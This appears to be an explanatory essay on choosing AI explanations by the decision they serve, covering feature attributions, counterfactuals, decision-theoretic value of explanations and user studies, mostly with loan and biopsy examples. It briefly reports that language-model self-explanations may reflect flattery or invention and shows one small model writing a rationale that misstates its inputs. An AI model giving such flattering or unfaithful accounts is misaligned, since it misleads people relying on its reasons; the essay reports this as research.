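# Choosing AI explanations by the decision they serve, and testing the choice with user studies

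## What is an AI explanation, and what could make one useful?

An AI explanation is information that helps a person understand why a model gave a particular output. The field that studies how to produce such information is called explainable AI. A model takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or a recommended answer. Some models, such as a list of four rules, are simple enough to understand without further explanation. The most accurate models on large datasets are often harder to understand. They may combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and even experts struggle to say why two cases received different predictions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) concluded that a complex model cannot serve as its own best explanation, so people need a simpler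 approximation of it.

Many predictions need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting mail by postal code in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For instance, a bank may want its lending model to be fair but be unable to state fairness as a formula. Someone then has to judge the model's reasons.

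### One loan model, four decisions

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. A rejected applicant has to decide what to change before applying again. A compliance officer has to decide whether the model relied on information the law forbids it to use, such as gender or race. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow or override the model's recommendation. An engineer has to work out why the model makes mistakes and whether it is fit to use.

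Each of these is a downstream task, meaning a decision or judgement a person makes with the help of a model's output and its explanation. The applicant and the compliance officer come from *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024). One person can face more than one such task. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for someone subject to an automated decision: to understand it, contest it, and get a different result next time.

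### Five kinds of explanation

A real loan application helps show what these people might receive. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a credit model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and examined its prediction for one applicant, who was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model estimated a 94% chance of default. The feature attribution and written rationale in the table below come from that case. The other samples are illustrations with invented figures.

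| Type | Sample output for this application |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Loan amount +0.33; venture purpose −0.07; income −0.06; age −0.01 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Had you asked for $30,000, the model would have predicted repayment. |
| Example-based explanation | Of the five past applicants most like you, four defaulted. |
| Rule | If the loan exceeds 80% of yearly income and the applicant rents, the model almost always predicts default. |
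| Written rationale | The risk is "high due to their age, income, and home ownership status". |

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its influence on the prediction. Here, a plus sign means the feature raised the predicted risk. The two dominant methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate these numbers differently.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to those results by minimising $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$. The first term measures how badly $g$ matches the real model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the case, and the second penalises complexity. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. They hold only near the case, and if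 the real model bends sharply even there, no weighted sum will match it well.

SHAP divides the gap between the average prediction and the model's prediction for a particular case among that case's features. In a simplified example with two features and made-up numbers, the average predicted risk is 22%. Adding the loan amount first raises the expected prediction to 98%, and adding income then lowers it to 94%. In the other order, income lowers it from 22% to 15%, and the loan amount then raises it to 94%. The loan amount therefore contributes 76 points in one order and 79 in the other, and its SHAP value is the average, 77.5. The value for income is −5.5. The two values add up to 72, the gap between 22 and 94. In general, $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$, where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the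 gap satisfies this condition together with two others they considered reasonable. With many features there are too many orders to calculate, so software estimates the values from samples.

Users cannot predict from the proof what the two methods will show them. Pratama and Tseng found that, across the cases they explained, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but showed no statistically significant agreement on the order. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. The numbers in the table are averages of rescaled scores from both methods, so they do not add up to the gap as SHAP values alone would.

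A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the prediction. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The explanation usually gives the smallest change that works, but Wachter and colleagues pointed out that several different changes may help more, since some things are easier to alter than others. A counterfactual doesn't require explaining how the model works internally. It describes only the model, so it doesn't show whether a higher income would have made the applicant more likely to repay.

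An example-based explanation shows similar cases and their outcomes, and leaves the reader to work out what the cases have in common. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an online IBM demonstration that lists past customers who resemble an applicant named Robert, shows their repayment records and highlights the matching details. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, intended this kind of explanation for a loan officer, who could check a recommendation against comparable files.

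Rules, also known as anchors, state conditions under which changes to the rest of the application should almost never alter the prediction. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes how to find the shortest set of conditions under which the model repeats its prediction at least, say, 95% of the time, estimating that percentage by sampling. Near the boundary between approval and rejection, such rules can become long or cover very few cases, a drawback noted in *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), an astronomy paper that considers the method. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original anchor experiments, including one on loans from the Lending Club website, and found rules that contradict each other in all three datasets. Two customers who compared their letters could therefore find that both rules applied to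 the same person but gave opposite predictions.

The written rationale is the newest type and the easiest to read. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the main attributions, with their plus and minus signs, and instructed it to explain the decision in two or three sentences. The resulting text was fluent, but it presented age, income and venture purpose as raising this applicant's predicted risk, when each had lowered it. It also omitted the loan amount, which had about three times the influence of any other factor. This is one case from a model of only 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show that a model given correct attributions can still write an incorrect explanation.

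Sometimes the language model makes the prediction itself and then explains it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these self-explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection and may reflect flattery of the user, bias or invention. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a language model's behaviour better after reading its explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong guesses. These findings are compatible, because an explanation can be informative on average and still be false about the particular application a loan officer has to decide.

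### Faithfulness, sparsity and robustness

Researchers often compare explanations by their properties, three of which matter most here. One is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The rationale above is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a plausible reason for a choice need not be what produced it.

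An explanation can also be faithful to the model but incomplete. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a previous default ranked sixteenth of seventeen features. Earlier defaults still mattered through the bank's own loan grade, which already took them into account. A rejection letter that left out the old default would be faithful to the model but would mislead the applicant.

Sparsity is how few features an explanation mentions. Robustness is how little it changes between similar inputs. Two applicants with nearly identical files, for example, should not receive unrelated reasons. The credit model also did poorly on robustness. When Pratama and Tseng sorted the explained cases into five groups of similar ones, the attributions within a group typically varied by more than their average size.

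The three properties can conflict. Nofshin and colleagues imagine a model whose output depends on all of its 100 inputs. A fully faithful explanation has to list every input, while a short one has to omit some that affected the output. The conflict disappears if the model only compares a single number with a threshold. A perfect score on one property is also not worth much alone, since an attribution that assigns zero to every feature is perfectly sparse but contains no information. Each property also has several competing formulas, and Nofshin and colleagues cite a survey that counted more than 20 for robustness.

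### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests of an explanation's quality into three levels, and most later work uses their scheme.

The cheapest level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. A researcher picks a formal measure, such as the number of features in an explanation, and computes it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the measure.

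In human-grounded evaluation, people do a task simplified so that they need no special training. They may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or predict how changing the input would change the output (counterfactual simulation). An easier task tested in place of the real decision is called a proxy task.

Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task, real data and the people who do the work. For the bank, that means loan officers deciding on loan applications. This kind of evaluation costs the most and gives the most direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed comparing the explanation with one that a human expert would write, which is a demanding standard.

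Eight years later, few researchers had gone beyond the bottom level. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a study with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not for the common phrase "user study". Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, estimated that about 20% of projects that evaluate explanations test them with people.

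### Good score, good impression, good decision

Whether a study with people shows that an explanation is useful depends on what the researchers measure. Suh and colleagues found many studies that simply asked participants whether they found a method explainable, which records only an impression. The loan rationale might well do better on that question than a column of signed numbers, but an applicant who believed it would worry about age and income and ask for the same $92,000 again. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people judging the fat content of meals preferred one type of explanation but caught the AI's errors better with another.

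Formal scores can also mislead because even a perfectly faithful attribution may lack the information an applicant needs. This applicant could not tell from "loan amount +0.33" how much less to ask for.

Davis, Glenski and colleagues argued in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) that an explanation is valuable only for its use, since there is normally no correct explanation to compare it with. They proposed giving people a prediction and comparing how well they do a downstream task with and without the explanation. For the rejected applicant, that would mean checking whether people who read the explanation are more likely to choose a change that gets the loan approved.

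## Why would the best explanation differ from one decision to another?

The same explanation of a prediction can be poor for one decision and useful for another. The rejected applicant could not work out from the column of attributions how much less to borrow, but a compliance officer might find the column more useful. The applicant can ignore the −0.01 beside age, but if the law forbids the bank to use age, that entry is the most important one for the officer, because it suggests that age had some influence on the prediction.

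### The argument

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the standard description of a decision from decision theory, in which a person chooses among actions, and how good each action is depends on a fact about the world that the person doesn't know when choosing. A physician, for example, decides on a biopsy without knowing whether the patient has the disease. At the bank, the loan officer doesn't know whether the applicant will repay, the applicant doesn't know which changes would bring approval, and the compliance officer doesn't know whether gender affected the prediction. Information that resolves one of these unknowns may not resolve the others.

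Different explanations reveal different facts, sometimes even about the same feature. Nofshin and colleagues point out that hearing that the model rarely uses gender does not help a loan officer checking for discrimination. The officer needs to know whether and how the model used gender for this application.

People can absorb only so much information, so the bank can't just hand over all the facts and let everyone find what they need. Most methods compute an explanation from the features of the case and the prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the outcome. It can help only people who have not got everything they could out of the file, and only if they can take it in. Nofshin and colleagues reasoned, before testing anyone, that a rejected applicant may want only the few most influential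 factors, while a compliance officer may want every detail, because even a slight use of an illegal attribute is a breach.

How much an explanation helps also depends on what the person already knows. A loan officer who always compares the loan with the applicant's income learns little from an explanation that highlights those two features, though a new colleague might learn a lot. In a blog post about the same work, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman (2025) describes how an explanation can help experienced people by letting them compare their own idea of how the features relate to the outcome with how the model uses them.

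So the ranking of explanations can change with the decision, though it won't always. Two decisions may depend on the same unknown, and some explanations, such as an attribution of zero to every input, are bad for all decisions. The argument rules out an explanation that is best for every decision only when the decisions depend on different unknowns and no explanation short enough to use covers them all.

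### Two correct answers about one applicant

An invented model with a single feature is enough to produce a reversal. The model scores loan applicants, and here a higher score is better. The feature $x$ is the applicant's monthly debt payments in hundreds of dollars, and the score is

$$f(x) = 10 - (x-5)^2.$$

The model favours people who pay about $500 a month. Perhaps those who pay much less have not shown that they can repay, and those who pay much more have little money left over.

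| Monthly debt payments | Score |
|---|---|
| $200 | 1 |
| $500 | 10 |
| $600 (the applicant) | 9 |
| $700 | 6 |
| $800 | 1 |

Half of the comparison group pays $200 and the other half $800, so the average score is 1. Because debt payments are the only feature, SHAP assigns them the whole gap between the score of 9 and this average, which is $9 - 1 = +8$. Another common explanation is the local slope, or gradient, which measures how the score responds to a very small change in the feature. Here the slope is $-2(x-5)$, which equals $-2$ at $x=6$.

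Both numbers are exactly right. The +8 explains why the applicant's score is so far above average, because the level of debt payments accounts for the whole difference. If the applicant is thinking of buying a car on credit for another $100 a month, the −2 is the useful number, because it shows that the score would fall to 6.

Swapping the explanations can mislead applicants. An applicant who reads +8 as a sign that debt payments help the score will buy the car and lose three points. If an applicant instead takes −2 to mean that debt payments hurt the score, they will conclude that it is high for some other reason, even though the model considers only debt payments.

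Neither number is much use for a third decision. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 5, and the applicant wants to know how much more debt they can take on and still be approved. The true limit is about $124 a month. The +8 doesn't help answer this, and extending the slope in a straight line gives $200, where the actual score is 1. A counterfactual explanation would give the limit directly.

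Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem extends well beyond this curve. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's number depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

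Suppose someone uses such an attribution to judge whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let $s_{\text{up}}$ be the lowest chance that they judge correctly, across all the models whose output rises, and $s_{\text{down}}$ the same for models whose output falls. If the models are flexible enough, then whatever rule the person uses to read the attribution,

$$s_{\text{up}} + s_{\text{down}} \le 1.$$

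Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a guess.

The proof changes the model far from the case being explained. In the debt example, the curve can stay as it is between $500 and $700 while the applicants at $200 and $800 score 9 instead of 1. The average rises to 9 and the applicant's SHAP value drops to zero, yet another $100 of debt still lowers the score by three points. With enough freedom to bend the curve elsewhere, any attribution can occur with any local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers misread values close to zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

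Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a guarantee that fails in the worst case can still hold for most real models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They then changed single features by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the attributions had indicated how the model would respond. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. A fixed rule turned each attribution into an answer, so the experiments measured the information in the attributions but not how people would interpret them.

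These 2022 results help explain the disagreement between SHAP and LIME that Pratama and Tseng found in 2026. The two methods may both have been accurate, because they describe different things. LIME describes how the model behaves near the applicant, while SHAP describes how far the applicant's prediction is from the average.

Bilodeau and colleagues concluded that researchers should first define the task, then look for a method that solves it directly, which may be as simple as running the model many times. For example, researchers may want to know whether an image model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that do react, with no false alarms.

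### Explanations as answers

Philosophers of science faced this problem long before anyone tried to explain a credit model. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Earlier accounts treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. Van Fraassen added the context in which someone asks the question, which determines what the alternatives are and what kind of information is relevant.

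"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he chose the apple over some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "He was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but a bad one to the first. The comparison group in SHAP plays the same role as van Fraassen's alternatives. Compared with applicants who pay $200 or $800, the debt payments of the applicant in the example are worth +8. Compared with applicants who pay $500 and score 10, they are worth −1. The first number explains why the score is 9 rather than 1, and the second why it is 9 rather than 10. If a bank prints either number without naming the comparison group, the reader can't tell which question it answers.

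To show how relevance varies, van Fraassen borrowed an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a faulty brake and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen denied that these four answers combine easily into one real explanation. For example, the planner takes the brakes as given and claims that the accident need not have happened without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and claims that better brakes would have prevented it.

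This seems a little too strong, since both claims can be true and one report could include both. But readers still wouldn't know from that report what to do, because that depends on whether they repair brakes or cut hedges.

Van Fraassen's critics thought he gave context too much power. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Salmon and Kitcher (1997) argued that "anything goes" on his view unless it is further constrained, and that pragmatic considerations alone don't make the traditional problems of explanation disappear. Van Fraassen did limit context to choosing among factors already accepted as scientifically relevant. The limits can be tighter for AI explanations, because anyone with access to the model can run it to check an explanation, and the outcome of a decision usually shows whether the explanation helped. A reassuring explanation isn't good just because the applicant wants reassurance.

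Guo and colleagues cite Buchholz's means-end account of explainable AI (2023) among earlier calls to connect explanations with a practical purpose. Buchholz starts from the principle that people ought to adopt the means that further their ends. On this account, whoever chooses an explanation method first has to settle what needs explaining, to whom, and for what goal. This goes further than the usual advice to suit the explanation to the audience, because one person can have several goals. An applicant interested in machine learning may want to know both why the bank rejected the application and how the system works, and each question needs a different explanation. Several methods may serve the same end, but describing the end more precisely narrows the choice.

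Buchholz considers counterfactual explanations suitable for an applicant who wants to identify and contest a bad decision, but not for one who is planning how to get a better result, because changing one circumstance often changes others. For example, an applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but also goes back to zero years with their employer, which may count against them in the model.

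### Four objections

One complete explanation can serve everyone if the model is small enough to show in full. In the debt example, a graph of the curve with the comparison group marked on it answers every question about the applicant at a glance, and nobody needs the +8 or the −2. But Pratama and Tseng's credit model had seventeen features, and a table with only five values for each would need about 763 billion rows.

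Van Fraassen replied, more radically, that even an all-knowing being would have no explanation of anything until it took an interest in a particular question. Information becomes an explanation only in relation to a question, much as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else. One can reject this view and still accept the argument, which assumes only that human attention is limited. The closest practical equivalent of a complete explanation would be a program that could correctly answer any question about the model. It would serve the applicant and the compliance officer equally well by telling them different things.

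**Even if every task requires faithfulness, researchers can't use it to rank explanations before considering the tasks.** The compliance officer's case shows why an explanation should accurately reflect the model. Nofshin and colleagues note the harm in an explanation that wrongly clears the model of using an illegal attribute. But the +8 and the −2 are both perfectly faithful, and each is the wrong thing to show someone with the other question.

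Guo and colleagues go further and state that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding. The car purchase shows how an inaccurate explanation can still be good enough. "Each extra $100 of debt costs you about two points" is false, since the first $100 takes off three, but an applicant who believes it will still correctly decide not to buy the car. The same sentence would be dangerous to someone working out how much debt is safe. An explanation has to be accurate about the fact that determines the decision, and nobody can tell which inaccuracies are harmless until they know what the decision is. Insisting on faithfulness is a sensible precaution when the decision is unknown or many people will use the explanation for different purposes.

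**Understanding has value before anyone knows its use.** *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts that no single explanation suits every case. But it calls the usual picture, in which methods deliver explanations to particular people in particular contexts, "crucially incomplete" because that picture leaves out coordinated research into how trained AI systems are organised inside. The history of science supports this objection. Van Fraassen himself lists searches for explanation that proved very fruitful, such as the search for details of atomic structure that would explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

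Van Fraassen's answer was that these searches produced better theories, which people could then use to answer all sorts of questions. The same distinction applies to AI. Research into a model's internal organisation accumulates facts, and it would be foolish to demand a use for each one in advance. But when someone selects a few of those facts and presents them to a person as a good explanation, it is fair to ask what that person can now do better. Guo and colleagues allow researchers to name a whole class of decisions, rather than just one, and look for an explanation that is informative across the class.

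**An explanation can serve a person's right to contest a decision, which accuracy does not measure.** A commenter on Hullman's post raised this objection. Suppose an AI advises against a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant has less job security because they are trans. A loan officer might approve the loan for that reason. If the bank measures success by repayments, the explanation may have made the decision worse. The commenter thought the bank should provide it anyway, because subjecting people to a system they can't see into imposes someone else's values on them, and an explanation may partly repair that. Another commenter pointed out that a radiologist responsible for a diagnosis can have good reason to want an explanation even if explanations make diagnoses slightly less accurate on average.

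Hullman agreed that a full account should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly. Much of the objection concerns such cases. An applicant who has been refused a loan must decide whether there are grounds for an appeal and what they are. An explanation that exposes an error or an unlawful reason helps with that decision, regardless of its effect on the bank's repayment rate. Choosing how to measure an explanation therefore means choosing whose decision counts, and a bank that tests explanations only on its own loan officers puts its own decisions ahead of its applicants'.

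This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The bank may still owe an applicant the reasons for a refusal, as a matter of respect, even if the applicant has no grounds for appeal and doesn't intend to apply again. In that case, the duty to explain doesn't depend on whether the explanation improves anyone's decision, so measuring that improvement can't show whether the bank has met the duty.

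## How much could an explanation improve a given decision?

Researchers can estimate how much an explanation could improve a decision before they show it to anyone. Without that estimate, a disappointing study is hard to interpret. If loan officers decide no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation may be bad, or the task may have left no room for improvement. Guo and colleagues use decision theory to tell these cases apart. The version of their framework presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 defines three values of an explanation: what it could be worth in the best case, how much of that a particular group of people still lacks, and what it is worth when those people use it.

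### The parts of a decision

The framework requires researchers to write down five things. Here they are for a physician who is deciding whether to order a biopsy.

| Part | Symbol | For the physician |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | Whether the patient has the disease |
| Action | $a$ | Order a biopsy or don't |
| Utility | $u(a,s)$ | How good each action is if the patient has the disease, and if not |
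| Signal | $V$ | Whatever the physician sees first: the patient's file, a prediction, an explanation |
| Distribution | $p(v,s)$ | How often each signal occurs together with each state |

Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal agent who knows the whole distribution, updates on the signal by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. This agent is not all-knowing. If 70% of patients with a certain file have the disease, the agent knows the 70% but can't tell which patients they are. The agent's average payoff with signal $V$ is

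$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big].$$

A real physician with the same signal may get lucky with one patient but can't beat $R_V$ on average, so $R_V$ is a ceiling. An agent with no signal has to treat every patient the same way and earns

$$R_\varnothing=\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big].$$

The difference between the two, $R_V-R_\varnothing$, is the value of the information in the signal.

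### A biopsy example

Suppose a clinic sees four equal-sized groups of patients. In one group 90% have the disease, in two groups 50% do, and in the last group 10% do. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth a fixed amount $e$, so the ideal agent orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above $e$. A high $e$ is appropriate when the biopsy is dangerous, and a low $e$ when it is safe and the disease needs early treatment.

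Explanation 1 highlights a sign that only the 90% group has, and Explanation 2 highlights one that only the 10% group has. Neither helps tell the remaining three groups apart.

When $e=0.8$ and the agent has no information, ordering biopsies for everyone has an average payoff of 0.5 and ordering none has a payoff of 0.8, so the agent orders none. Explanation 1 lets the agent identify the 90% group and order biopsies only for that group, which raises the average payoff to $(0.9+0.8+0.8+0.8)/4=0.825$. Explanation 2 shows that the 10% group doesn't need biopsies, but the agent wasn't going to order them anyway. The average risk in the other three groups is 63%, which is still too low to justify a biopsy, so the payoff stays at 0.8.

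| Payoff for no biopsy | No information | Explanation 1 alone | Explanation 2 alone | Complete file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e=0.8$ | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| $e=0.5$ | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| $e=0.2$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

At $e=0.2$ the ranking reverses. The agent now orders a biopsy for everyone by default, so the useful information is which patients can safely skip it. Explanation 2 yields a gain of 0.025, and explanation 1 yields none.

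The loan applicant and the compliance officer needed different explanations because they were asking about different facts. These two physicians both want to know whether the patient has the disease, but the better explanation still depends on what is at stake. The two explanations are equally short and accurate, so choosing between them requires knowing $e$.

The middle row shows that information is worth most when the decision would be close without it. At $e=0.5$, either explanation gains 0.1, four times what the better one gains in the other rows. If $e$ is above 0.9 or below 0.1, even the complete file is worthless because nothing in it would change what the agent does.

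### Why the ideal agent learns nothing new

An ideal agent with the complete file already knows the patient's group, so adding explanation 1 leaves the payoff at 0.825.

Guo and colleagues use a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to prove that this holds for every explanation computed from the file and the prediction. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states the theorem for two signals, $P$ and $Q$. $Q$ is a "garbling" of $P$ if someone who has $P$ could produce $Q$ from it, possibly using a random device such as dice, without learning anything more about the state. Blackwell proved that $P$ is at least as good as $Q$ for every ideal agent in every decision problem exactly when $Q$ is a garbling of $P$.

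Now let $X$ be the file, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Z$ the explanation. Someone with $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ can compute $Z$, so all three together are a garbling of the first two. Someone with all three can throw $Z$ away, so the first two are also a garbling of all three. Each is therefore at least as good as the other, and

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}.$$

The model's prediction also gives the ideal agent no new information, since the model computed it from the patient's file. The same is true of LIME's explanations. LIME chooses its altered copies of a case at random, and random choices unrelated to the patient's health can't add information about it. Similar past cases add nothing either, because the ideal agent already knows how often patients like this one have the disease.

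In a later blog post, *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman makes a point she calls counterintuitive, that changing the explanation method doesn't change the most an explanation could improve the decision. If the file contains little that bears on the decision, replacing SHAP with LIME or a counterfactual can't make the task suitable for testing explanations.

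The result doesn't apply when the explanation contains information that isn't in the file. If the model's input includes a blood test that the physician hasn't seen, an explanation that mentions the test gives even an ideal agent new information.

### What people can still gain

Real people fall short of this ideal, and Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker whom an explanation could help.

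One physician is misinformed, and reads the file but takes in its contents inaccurately, as if some of the entries had been scrambled. An explanation helps this physician if its connection with the disease is easier to grasp than the file's. Guo and colleagues think that people who offer feature attributions usually assume this without stating it.

The other physician knows the right probabilities but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. This physician can compare the model's reasons with their own to judge how likely the prediction is to be right, and so how much weight to give it.

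Both need to know something about the disease already. Someone who doesn't know how symptoms or predictions relate to it cannot judge an attribution, and would need a direct statement such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from a different theory in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They distinguished between understanding the model, understanding the task, and knowing when the model is wrong. They found that, without assumptions about people's intuitions, an explanation can improve only people's understanding of the model.

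### Three values and their formulas

If the explanation is worth nothing to an ideal agent who has the file, the agent's gain from the explanation can't serve as the measure of its potential. Guo and colleagues use the value of the whole file instead, because an explanation computed from the file can at best help someone get everything out of it. This is the **theoretical value**:

$$\Delta_{\text{theoretical}}=R_X-R_\varnothing .$$

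In the clinic, the possible improvement is 0.025 when $e=0.8$. Part of this improvement, $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, may be available from the explanation alone, and the rest requires the file as well. The full 0.025 is available from Explanation 1 alone. None of it is available from Explanation 2 alone, but that explanation could still help a physician who reads the file more carefully because of it.

The **human-complementary value** takes account of what people already know. Researchers first collect decisions $A^H$ that people make without the explanation. They then work out how well the ideal agent could do by seeing only those decisions, and compare that with the ceiling:

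$$\Delta_{\text{complementary}}=R_X-R_{A^H}.$$

They use the ideal agent here, rather than people's actual scores, to separate information people lack from information they have but use badly. The formula assumes that people know nothing relevant beyond the file. If a physician has examined the patient and noticed something that isn't in the file, the ceiling is $R_{X\cup A^H}$ instead.

The **behavioural value** comes from an experiment. Researchers give the explanation to some people at random and compare average payoffs:

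$$\Delta_{\text{behavioural}}=B-B_{\neg\mathcal{E}},$$

where $B$ is the payoff with the explanation and $B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ the payoff without it. It can be negative.

Two hypothetical physicians show how the values can differ, again with $e=0.8$. The first orders biopsies only for the 90% group. These decisions reflect all the relevant information in the file, so the complementary value is zero and no explanation can improve them.

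The second physician orders biopsies for the 90% group and one of the 50% groups, and earns $(0.9+0.5+0.8+0.8)/4=0.75$, which is worse than ordering none. The patients this physician selects have an average risk of 70%. An ideal agent who saw only the selections would therefore order no biopsies and earn 0.8, which makes the complementary value 0.025. But if explanation 1 persuades the physician to order biopsies only for the 90% group, their payoff rises by 0.075, from 0.75 to 0.825.

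The behavioural value is then three times the theoretical value. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task. Most of the gain does not depend on the explanation, since telling the physician that a biopsy is rarely worthwhile here would have produced 0.05 of it.

In her 2025 post, Hullman recommends calculating the values in the order given here. If the theoretical value is low, researchers should look for another task. If the complementary value is low, these people have little to learn from the file. The experiment is worth running only if both are high, and researchers can then use the two values to judge how large a gain would be impressive.

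### Chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues tried the method on a real medical dataset, in which the state was whether a patient had heart dysfunction. They fine-tuned a vision model to predict this from chest X-rays and explained its predictions with LIME, SHAP and similar past cases. They derived the human decisions by applying a fixed rule to findings in the radiologists' written reports, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs.

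The possible gain was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline payoff, so by this measure the task was a good one for testing explanations. But the explanations alone contained little information that the radiologists' decisions didn't already reflect. Nearly all of the possible gain depended on information in the images, and an explanation could achieve that part only by helping a radiologist see more in them.

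The figure measures how much an explanation could improve the decisions, but not whether any explanation would, because the radiologists wrote their reports without seeing the explanations. They were also not choosing between the actions that Guo and colleagues scored. Mentioning an enlarged heart in a report is not the same as deciding to order an invasive procedure, and a rule that converts reports into decisions may lose information that the radiologist had. That would make the possible gain look larger than it is.

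### Two older studies with opposite results

Besides an audit of a language model, the paper reanalyses two experiments from before 2025 in which people judged pieces of text with an AI's help. One found large gains from explanations and the other found none.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the others. Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance, while a simple linear model was right 87% of the time. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

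| What participants saw besides the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and a heatmap of the most influential words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only because the AI was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would help. In one task, about 100 people per condition judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's prediction and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the prediction highlighted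 scored 88%.

Book reviews and questions from a law school admission test gave the same overall result. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's prediction, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, because people followed its wrong predictions (over-reliance). Expert-written explanations did no better.

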